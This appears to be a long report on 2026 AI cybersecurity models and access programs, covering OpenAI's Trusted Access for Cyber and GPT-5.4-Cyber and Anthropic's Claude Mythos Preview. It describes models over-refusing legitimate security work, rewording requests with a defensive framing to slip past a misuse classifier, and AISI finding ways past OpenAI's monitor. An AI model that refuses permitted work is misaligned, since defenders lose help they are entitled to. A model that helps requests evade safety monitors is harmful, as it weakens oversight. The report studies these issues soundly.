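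OpenAI's published scores don't show whether the new training reduced needless refusals, as OpenAI intended. They measure the share of answers that were "not unsafe" on two sets of difficult requests, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. On requests taken from real use, with identifying details removed, GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% and GPT-5.2 96.6%. On requests that OpenAI had made up to cover rarer situations, GPT-5.4 scored 98.7% and GPT-5.2 99.3%. The two models are about equally safe by this measure.

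Users could also avoid the stricter checks by switching to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on March 17 and rated below High. It was only slightly weaker than GPT-5.4 in individual hacking skills, scoring 81.32% on the professional hacking puzzles, about seven points lower, and 83.33% on CVE-Bench, about three points lower. The gap may be wider in long attacks on a network.

### Developers whose work OpenAI flagged

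OpenAI had warned in February that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers. Complaints began within days.

On February 12, a developer with a Pro subscription noticed that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that the program's logs showed GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex (*Ask HN*, 2026). The switch happened again even after the developer had verified their identity with OpenAI.

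usefulposter posted another complaint on Hacker News that day, titled *OpenAI requires ID verification for GPT-5.3-Codex, silently reroutes requests*. One reply called it "stealing" to charge for one model and supply a worse one. Another commenter said a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users wrongly, that the company appeared to have fixed it, and that most people didn't need to do anything.

Users had particular reason to be annoyed that they weren't told about rerouting. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a statement that the company planned to add rerouting notices to Codex. Without those notices, a developer might have blamed a drop in quality on a temporary problem with the model or on their own code.

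The bug may explain many of the February complaints, but false flags continued after it. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, the developer Vaughan (2026) collected reports from the public page where Codex users file problems. In an April report, a user who was reworking the visual interface of their own software said none of the prompts had involved security. Another user was taking part in a machine-learning competition, and a third was rewriting a video downloader that used a file of their own browser cookies. An OpenAI representative responded to one complaint by saying it would help the company tune its classifier.

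Vaughan also listed kinds of work that seemed to set off the classifier, including login systems, network protocols, tests of a program's security and code that reads unfamiliar file formats. These resemble parts of an attack. Login code, for example, handles credentials, as does a program that steals them. The interface case is harder to explain because the fast classifier should have let it pass as unrelated to security. Either that stage also made a mistake or something earlier on the account had raised suspicion.

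All of these are users' own reports of what they were doing, and people who had no trouble had no reason to write. The reports show that false flags reached well beyond security work, but not how common they were. OpenAI later said it expected its checks to affect only a small portion of the traffic to its developer service. The reports and OpenAI's statement could both be true, because even a small portion of a very large number of requests can interrupt many people.

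Vaughan advised developers to state a defensive purpose at the start. They should ask Codex to look for weaknesses in a login module "so we can fix them before release", rather than ask it to find vulnerabilities. If this works, attackers could get past the monitor by typing the same words. OpenAI later gave similar advice on a help page, but added that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it.

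The same help page, written for the later GPT-5.6 models, describes a gentler form of rerouting. When a request needs an extra safety check, the user may get the option to retry it with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently. But according to the page, many risky requests in a short time can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, whatever the topic. In a busy week, this could slow down all of a defender's other work too.

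The false flags continued. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update to Codex in July caused it to treat routine uploads of code to private storage as attempts to steal data. In the autumn, false flags also began to affect people who reverse engineer their own devices, for instance to remove advertising from a television. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes a user who had worked on Samsung televisions and lost an OpenAI account for "cyber abuse", at a cost of about $500. The user said they had never looked for vulnerabilities. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

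Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted in the same article, was by then buying hardware to run AI models himself, and he complained that the large companies changed their rules without warning. He had already used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. OpenAI's monitoring does not cover models that researchers or anyone else run on their own machines.

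## April 7, 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI sold its High-rated models to the general public and relied on monitoring to catch misuse. Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale on April 7. The general-purpose model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a program of the same name, under which selected organizations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

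Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which suggests that other companies' general-purpose models would develop it too.

### What Anthropic's researchers found

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access and asking the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. They read the code, ran the program to check their suspicions, and wrote a report with a proof of concept if they found anything. A final copy filtered out reports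 that were false or trivial.

The published finds include:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times
- a flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, for which the model also wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine
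- several flaws in Linux that the model linked together to turn an ordinary user's account into full control

The flaws Claude Mythos Preview found aren't all equally serious. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

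The work was cheap compared with expert labor. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but no one could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

### The Firefox test

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 but successfully exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. By comparison, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

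In the test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, the model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. It must work out which ones an attacker could use, then develop one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. Anthropic ran five trials per category, or 250 in all. If the 181 successes come from those 250 trials, the success rate was about 72%.

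The 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine, because the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all of them were repeated attacks on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

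A broader test gave a similar result. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step at best, and only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. That is a low success rate, but an attacker can afford to try every entry point and use only the attacks that work.

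### How much outsiders could check

In April, Anthropic could disclose very little about the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, because over 99% of them had no patch yet and describing them would have helped attackers. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Anthropic can use these later to prove that it already had a given report in April, but not that the report is correct.

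Anthropic also hired security contractors to check a sample of 198 reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if that rate held, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

The rate doesn't seem to have held. A progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical and that people had since assessed. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were actually high or critical. The model had therefore overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

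By then, the volunteers and companies who maintain the software had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had already given reasons for the small number of patches: most of the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw still lay ahead, maintainers were already overloaded, and some patch without announcing it.

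### Could cheaper models have done the same?

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The best-known evidence for this view came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty function from FreeBSD, along with some context. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments companies use to price AI text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the whole chain of errors behind it.

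But Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing which function to show the models. A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check three times on each of six models, and only one gave the right answer every time. Fort acknowledged that a tool that flags repaired code would overwhelm maintainers with false reports.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the missing step by giving five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and running each model eight times. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, with a partly correct answer in two of its eight runs. The test is a useful reply to Fort, but it isn't a fair comparison with Mythos Preview either. Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and a model that finds a flaw once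 in a few hundred attempts will almost always miss it in eight.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead is therefore stronger for building exploits than for spotting flaws. Fort conceded that the small models could discuss how to attack FreeBSD, but that none came up with the multi-step delivery that made the real exploit work.

### AISI's first evaluation

AISI, which had no model to sell, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. GPT-5.4 had succeeded 52.4% of the time, with a wide margin of error.

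The more important test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

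Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. Neither range had anyone defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. In another outside test reported in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, which supports AISI's caution.

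The result was out of date by May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic feared that releasing the model publicly would help attackers before defenders had time to fix the flaws it could find. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Developing an exploit no longer required much expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for one in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning.

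Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not require it to withhold the model. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems.

Anthropic also lacked a filter it trusted. It sorts security requests much as OpenAI does, into prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual use such as looking for vulnerabilities. For Glasswing partners, it monitors all three categories but blocks none of them. On a public model, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones, which would also have stopped many defenders. It decided to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work the safeguards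 interrupted. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview publicly.

These measures were meant to gain time before other companies had comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many to have them within 6 to 12 months. By late May, 75 of 530 reported flaws had been patched. The model had made flaws much easier to find, so most of the time was going to checking and repairing them.

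### How Project Glasswing chose its partners

Anthropic named 12 launch members, including itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to "over 40" other organizations that it didn't name. Axios put the total at around 40 organizations, but Anthropic later wrote of roughly 50 initial partners, which fits its April figures better.

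The unnamed organizations had to build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic's terms limited them to security work. They could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate program. Choosing the makers of widely used software makes sense because one repair at Apple or in Linux protects many people. It does less for a hospital or water utility that has to defend its own network, and debate over the small number of partners continued through the spring.

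On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also gave a clearer standard for partners, estimating that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. On October 6, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, which is much closer to OpenAI's approach.

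### The Pentagon's label and the NSA

Anthropic was offering the government a security tool while part of the government was trying to get rid of Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

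The label kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but left it free to work with other agencies. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House was discussing terms for giving those agencies access to Mythos. The Energy and Treasury departments, for example, could use the model to find vulnerabilities in the power grid and the banks. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" but thought the government had to evaluate every leading model. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and both sides called the meeting productive.

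Then, on April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources, one of whom said use was spreading within the department. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not verify the story, and the NSA did not comment. If the report is true, one part of the Pentagon was adopting a supplier's newest model while the Pentagon's lawyers argued in court that the supplier endangered national security. The 180-day removal period ran until early September, so the NSA had not necessarily missed the deadline, but adopting a new Anthropic model plainly went against the order's purpose.

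In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

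### Reports of unauthorized access

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The members met in a private chat channel devoted to unreleased AI models, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) relays that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

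Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had reached its own core systems or gone beyond the vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. It did not confirm who the users were, how they got in or what they did.

If Bloomberg's account is right, careful selection of partners didn't keep the group out, because it came in through a contractor. Anthropic's misuse monitoring might not have helped either, because it looks for dangerous security requests and wouldn't flag an unauthorized user who asks harmless questions.

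## April 14, 2026: how GPT-5.4-Cyber differs from GPT-5.4

A week after Anthropic withheld its new model, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4, which the public had been using since March. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned the variant to lower the refusal boundary for "legitimate cybersecurity work" and had added capabilities for advanced defensive work. The only new capability it named was binary reverse engineering.

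It is unclear how new this was. GPT-5.4 could already do some reverse engineering, one of the skills tested by the professional hacking puzzles on which it scored 88%. GPT-5.3-Codex had also reverse-engineered a modified server program on OpenAI's cyber range. The April model may therefore have become better at this work, stopped refusing it, or both. In May, OpenAI listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks for which approved TAC members would get fewer classifier refusals from GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model. If members could soon do this work without a special model, much of the April change probably came from loosening restrictions.

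OpenAI needed a separate model because the basic level of TAC loosens only the checks outside the model, such as the classifiers that block messages. Changing which requests the model itself refuses requires training it again, typically on security requests paired with full answers.

### Permissiveness and capability

A model's permissiveness is how often it agrees to attempt a task, and its capability is how often it succeeds when it tries. A security team that counts only completed tasks measures the product of the two rates.

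Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 security tasks but refuses to attempt 50 of the 100. If the refusals fall evenly across easy and hard tasks, it solves 80% of the 50 it attempts, which is 40. If its maker then retrains it to refuse only 5 tasks, it attempts 95 and solves 76. It completes nearly twice as many tasks, although its security skills haven't improved.

The result holds only if refusals are spread evenly across the tasks the model could solve and those it would fail. If all 50 refusals in the first case were for tasks the model could have solved, it would complete only 30. If they included the 20 tasks it would have failed anyway, it would complete 50. Real refusals are probably uneven, because models tend to decline whatever looks most like an attack. A penetration tester would then gain more from a permissive model than someone who mostly reviews code would.

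Refusals can distort published scores in the same way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models on security tasks, including the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of attempts at these puzzles and refused the rest, so it never failed a puzzle it tried, although those may have been unusually easy or harmless-looking. Two other models from the same family, Luna and Terra, solved 79.5% and 65.8%. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its skill.

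Testers can partly avoid this by turning off the outer checks, but the refusals that come from the model's own training remain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart within NIST, turned off these checks for the American models in its 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

In August, OpenAI published figures that separate the two kinds of refusal. It gave several later models a set of requests about advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits and bypassing login checks, and counted how often each complied. The last column below is hypothetical and shows how many tasks each model would solve if it had the invented model's 80% skill and refused evenly.

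| Model and access | Requests completed | Tasks solved at 80% skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, outer checks removed | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% | 76.0% |

Removing the outer checks made almost no difference on these requests. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, and only the models OpenAI had trained to be permissive complied often. OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests its standard model nearly always declines, so the gap would be much smaller in everyday security work. In May, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5 with ordinary TAC access could handle "the vast majority" of legitimate defensive work.

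The test did not include GPT-5.4-Cyber, whose refusal rate could be well above the 5% in the invented example. The later GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests, and OpenAI said security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

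A cyber model also isn't necessarily more skilled than the model it came from. OpenAI said that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and later called that preview "permissive-only". GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at some kinds of exploit development but worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thought this was because the model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. In April, OpenAI claimed "additional cyber capabilities" for GPT-5.4-Cyber but gave no measurement of them.

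### Finding a flaw without the source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. It has names for its parts and often comments that explain them. A compiler translates it into processor instructions, usually dropping the comments and many of the names, and customers often receive only this compiled version. Existing tools can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but with placeholder names and no explanations. An expert can take days or weeks to work out what the program does.

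Suppose a company makes a controller for office doors. One function in its software receives a visitor's name from the front desk's computer and copies it into a space of 64 bytes, enough for about 63 plain letters and a marker that ends the text. The programmer forgot to check the length of the name before copying it. A hospital that uses the controller has only the compiled software, and it asks a security analyst to examine it with the model's help. The work might go like this:

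1. The analyst's tools show a function with a meaningless label. It sets aside 64 bytes and then repeats a short group of instructions.
2. The model recognizes that the repeated instructions copy text one byte at a time and stop only at the end marker. From the way the rest of the program uses the text, it suggests that the function handles visitors' names, and it gives the parts readable labels.
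3. It points out that the function never compares the length of the name with the 64 bytes available. A name of 200 bytes would overwrite 136 bytes of whatever the program stores next to that space.
4. It traces the places in the program that use this function. If one of them rejected long names beforehand, the missing check might be harmless. None does.
5. It proposes a fix, which is to measure the name first and reject it if the name and its end marker don't fit.

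This kind of flaw is a buffer overflow. An overlong name might only crash the controller, but in some programs the overwritten memory affects what the program does next, and the sender could take control. The analyst still has to verify the model's account, ideally on a spare controller that isn't connected to a door, because the model may have misread the instructions or missed a check elsewhere.

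The hospital can't fix the source code because it doesn't have it, but it can send the maker a precise report and set the front desk's computer to refuse long names until a patch arrives. A burglar who bought the same controller could discover that the check is missing the same way.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* mentions malware analysis as another use. A defender who finds a suspicious file on a company laptop usually has only the compiled program, without its source code. The defender needs to know which data the program takes, how it spreads and which outside machines it contacts, so that the company can search its other computers for the same signs and block those connections. Some malware authors scramble their code to slow this analysis.

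Old software raises a similar problem. A factory may depend on a machine whose manufacturer closed years ago and whose source code nobody kept. The compiled program is then the only full record of how the machine works. An analyst can use it to find dangerous inputs, or to write a description detailed enough to build a replacement from.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber's abilities in one paragraph of its April announcement. Willison found the announcement hard to follow and wrote that having to apply separately for the best tools didn't feel "particularly different" from Project Glasswing.

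The announcement contained no test scores for the new model. OpenAI did not say what examples it had used in the fine-tuning, how many there were, or which requests the model would still refuse. A defender who already had basic TAC access therefore couldn't tell how much they would gain from the extra application. OpenAI had reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed list of what the model will answer could help attackers decide which accounts to steal. That reason doesn't explain the missing scores, because OpenAI had published the same kind of scores for GPT-5.4 a few weeks earlier.

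OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-5.4-Cyber later either. The closest document is OpenAI's March 5 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its skill scores are a reasonable first guess for the cyber version, but its safety scores are of little use because OpenAI changed how the model handles refusals. In late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its safety reports, listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber but none for GPT-5.4-Cyber. The page shows only recent updates, so the missing card is weak evidence on its own.

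It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave the model its own risk assessment. In April it mentioned GPT-5.4's High rating but no separate rating for the cyber version. By August it was more explicit, saying it had tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and found it High but not Critical, and promising a system card. The scores OpenAI released with its later cyber models compare them with GPT-5.5 and its successors but don't include GPT-5.4-Cyber.

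Two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, could provide independent results. OpenAI said on April 16, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), that it had given them access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. A permissive model's capabilities are easier to measure because it refuses fewer of the testers' requests. Testing the safeguards also mattered because AISI had already found ways past OpenAI's conversation monitor.

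Neither body seems to have published its findings. By late October, AISI had posted evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, jointly with CAISI, Kimi K3, but none under the name GPT-5.4-Cyber. When OpenAI described its work with CAISI in June, it mentioned pre-release testing of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but not of GPT-5.4-Cyber. AISI and CAISI may have reported to OpenAI privately, or moved on to GPT-5.5, which came out nine days after GPT-5.4-Cyber.

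## February to April 2026: who could get access, and how they were checked

In April, OpenAI said more about who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber than about what the model could do. Access depended on the Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) program, and OpenAI kept adding checks to it from the February pilot through the rest of the year.

### Three routes into the program

Individual applicants submitted a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison. Researchers and teams who needed more capable or more permissive models had a third route, separate from those for individuals and companies. They could express interest, but OpenAI admitted people by invitation only.

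| Route | What the applicant submits | Who checks it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Photo of a government ID | Persona processes the ID; OpenAI decides | OpenAI's existing models, with fewer blocks on dual-use requests |
| Company | Request through its OpenAI representative | OpenAI | The same, for a team |
| Invited researcher or team | Expression of interest | OpenAI | More capable or permissive models |

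By early June, OpenAI had explained in a help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, that applicants might have to describe their organization and its security skills, the defensive work they had in mind, and the workspace they would use. OpenAI reviewed each request, and signing a contract didn't guarantee a company access to the most permissive model.

By July, the individual check covered the document, know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks run on new clients, and "trust signals" such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Device health presumably means whether the device shows signs of tampering or infection.

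OpenAI already had some experience with ID checks. In April 2025 it announced them for organizations that build on its models, and it let each ID verify only one organization every 90 days, Biometric Update reported. This limit makes it harder for a banned developer to keep returning under new company names.

At first, OpenAI also held back full access to GPT-5.3-Codex through its API, which lets other software call a model. Full API access would have let users automate the model at scale. Fortune reported that OpenAI was putting such sensitive uses behind further safeguards, including the new program.

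### What members could and couldn't do

OpenAI's February list of uses included penetration testing, malware analysis and red teaming, which means imitating a real attacker to see how well an organization copes. By June the list also included threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods.

Members on every route still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies. They could not extract other people's data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests. The ban also covered dual-use work done without the owner's permission or beyond what the owner had agreed to, even if the member called it research.

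Members with the basic level of access might be refused help with part of a job that OpenAI permitted. In May, OpenAI said that its safeguards would still stop verified members from getting help with stealth and persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking in). A red team that imitates a patient intruder needs both. OpenAI directed red teams and penetration testers to its separate cyber models, which required more vetting.

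### The April tiers

On April 14, OpenAI added tiers above the basic check. Members could request a higher tier if they were willing to show both who they were and that they worked in cyber defense. The highest tier included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI did not say how many tiers it had added or what evidence each required. Willison found that applicants for the top tier had to fill in a Google Form.

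OpenAI wanted to decide access by "clear, objective criteria" and to automate the decisions over time. It argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate for one company to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It was impractical because a small staff could not interview the thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams OpenAI was aiming for.

In April, though, OpenAI started the top tier with security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted. By June, it was also judging requests by the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A person has to make that judgment, whereas software can check identity by comparing a face with a passport. A vendor that protects 10,000 customers would do well by this standard, but a hospital's two-person IT team that defends only its own network would do badly, even though OpenAI said it wanted to reach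 legitimate defenders "large and small".

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people it admitted under the April plan. The closest figure is from September 3, when OpenAI said that thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, by then the name of its cyber defense offering. The 2,000 is well above "hundreds of teams", although one company can have several workspaces. The figure doesn't separate people who verified as individuals from employees of approved companies, or indicate how many ever used GPT-5.4-Cyber. Judging how selective the checks were would also require the number of refusals.

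### The first companies and the first grants

Two days after the April announcement, OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up to support the program. Eight are in finance: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank. The others are technology and security companies: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, NVIDIA, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI didn't say which of them had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

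None of the first 17 organizations named is a hospital, a water utility or a local government. The list resembles the group Anthropic had chosen a week earlier for Project Glasswing, and JPMorgan Chase was in both. OpenAI presumably picked these names because readers would recognize them, so they aren't a fair basis for judging a program for thousands of people. But in April they were the only public evidence of which organizations were getting access.

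OpenAI acknowledged that many organizations have no security team on duty around the clock. It hoped to help them indirectly through the $10 million in API credits it had promised in February. The first recipients were four security companies:

- Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of the software supply chain, the outside components that developers build into their own products
- Calif and Trail of Bits, which pair AI models with expert vulnerability researchers

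OpenAI did not say how much each received. It was looking for more teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This criterion favors established groups, but their fixes can protect many people who will never apply to TAC. OpenAI also said a separate program, Codex for Open Source, had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning.

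### Earlier proposals for checking customers

Researchers had proposed checking AI companies' customers well before TAC. The first proposals concerned access to computing power rather than to finished models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) pointed out that US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting the advanced chips used to train AI. In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify their foreign customers.

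*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) judged these checks feasible, partly because few customers rent enough computing power to matter, so a provider can examine each one closely. It cautioned that a well-funded actor trying to hide its identity might require more thorough measures. But OpenAI wanted to admit thousands of individuals to TAC, so each check had to be quick. The attackers it feared most, groups that run long campaigns with custom tools, are also among those best able to afford a convincing false identity.

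*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggested that a lab could ask users of a dual-use model to state how they intend to use it, then review their answers much as universities review risky research. It also proposed identity checks modeled on the ones banks use.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed using such checks to decide individual requests. A company would sort sensitive topics by risk and set a form of verification for each. It would refuse ambiguous requests unless the user had the right credentials. An ID check, costing less than $2 per person, would be enough for moderate risks. High risks would require proof of training or official approval, such as a biosafety certificate for questions about dangerous viruses.

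OpenAI's February rules were looser, since only people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. This spared most users a check, but an attacker could get some help before having to verify. OpenAI also had no obvious equivalent of a biosafety certificate to ask for, since most countries don't license penetration testers.

The closest match to TAC is in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which covers "differential access", the practice of giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. It describes three approaches, for models of increasing risk:

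- **Promote Access:** make the model widely available and encourage defenders to use it.
- **Manage Access:** check users and control which capabilities each group gets.
- **Deny by Default:** give the model to a select few, under close supervision.

One of the sample schemes in *Asymmetry by Design* would give many security researchers expanded access to abilities such as writing exploits, while monitoring what they do. TAC's April tiers are very close to this scheme, while Project Glasswing is nearer to the paper's "Deny by Default" approach. Nothing in OpenAI's announcements suggests that it took the plan from the paper, but the reasoning is the same. The paper argues that withholding tools from everyone creates an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get similar abilities elsewhere while defenders go without.

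*Asymmetry by Design* would prioritize defenders by how much others depend on them and how safely they can handle the tool. For a high-risk system, it would give access to security providers and critical infrastructure operators but not to small businesses. OpenAI, by contrast, promised access to defenders of every size, and its identity check can't measure how safely any of them would handle the model.

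### What an ID can't prove

Suppose a dental chain hires a penetration tester to break into its booking website, and she has passed the TAC check under her real name. The site sends patients to a payment page run by a different company, which hasn't agreed to be tested. Asking the model to attack the booking site is legitimate, but asking it to attack the payment page may be a crime. Checking her passport doesn't show which one she will ask it to attack.

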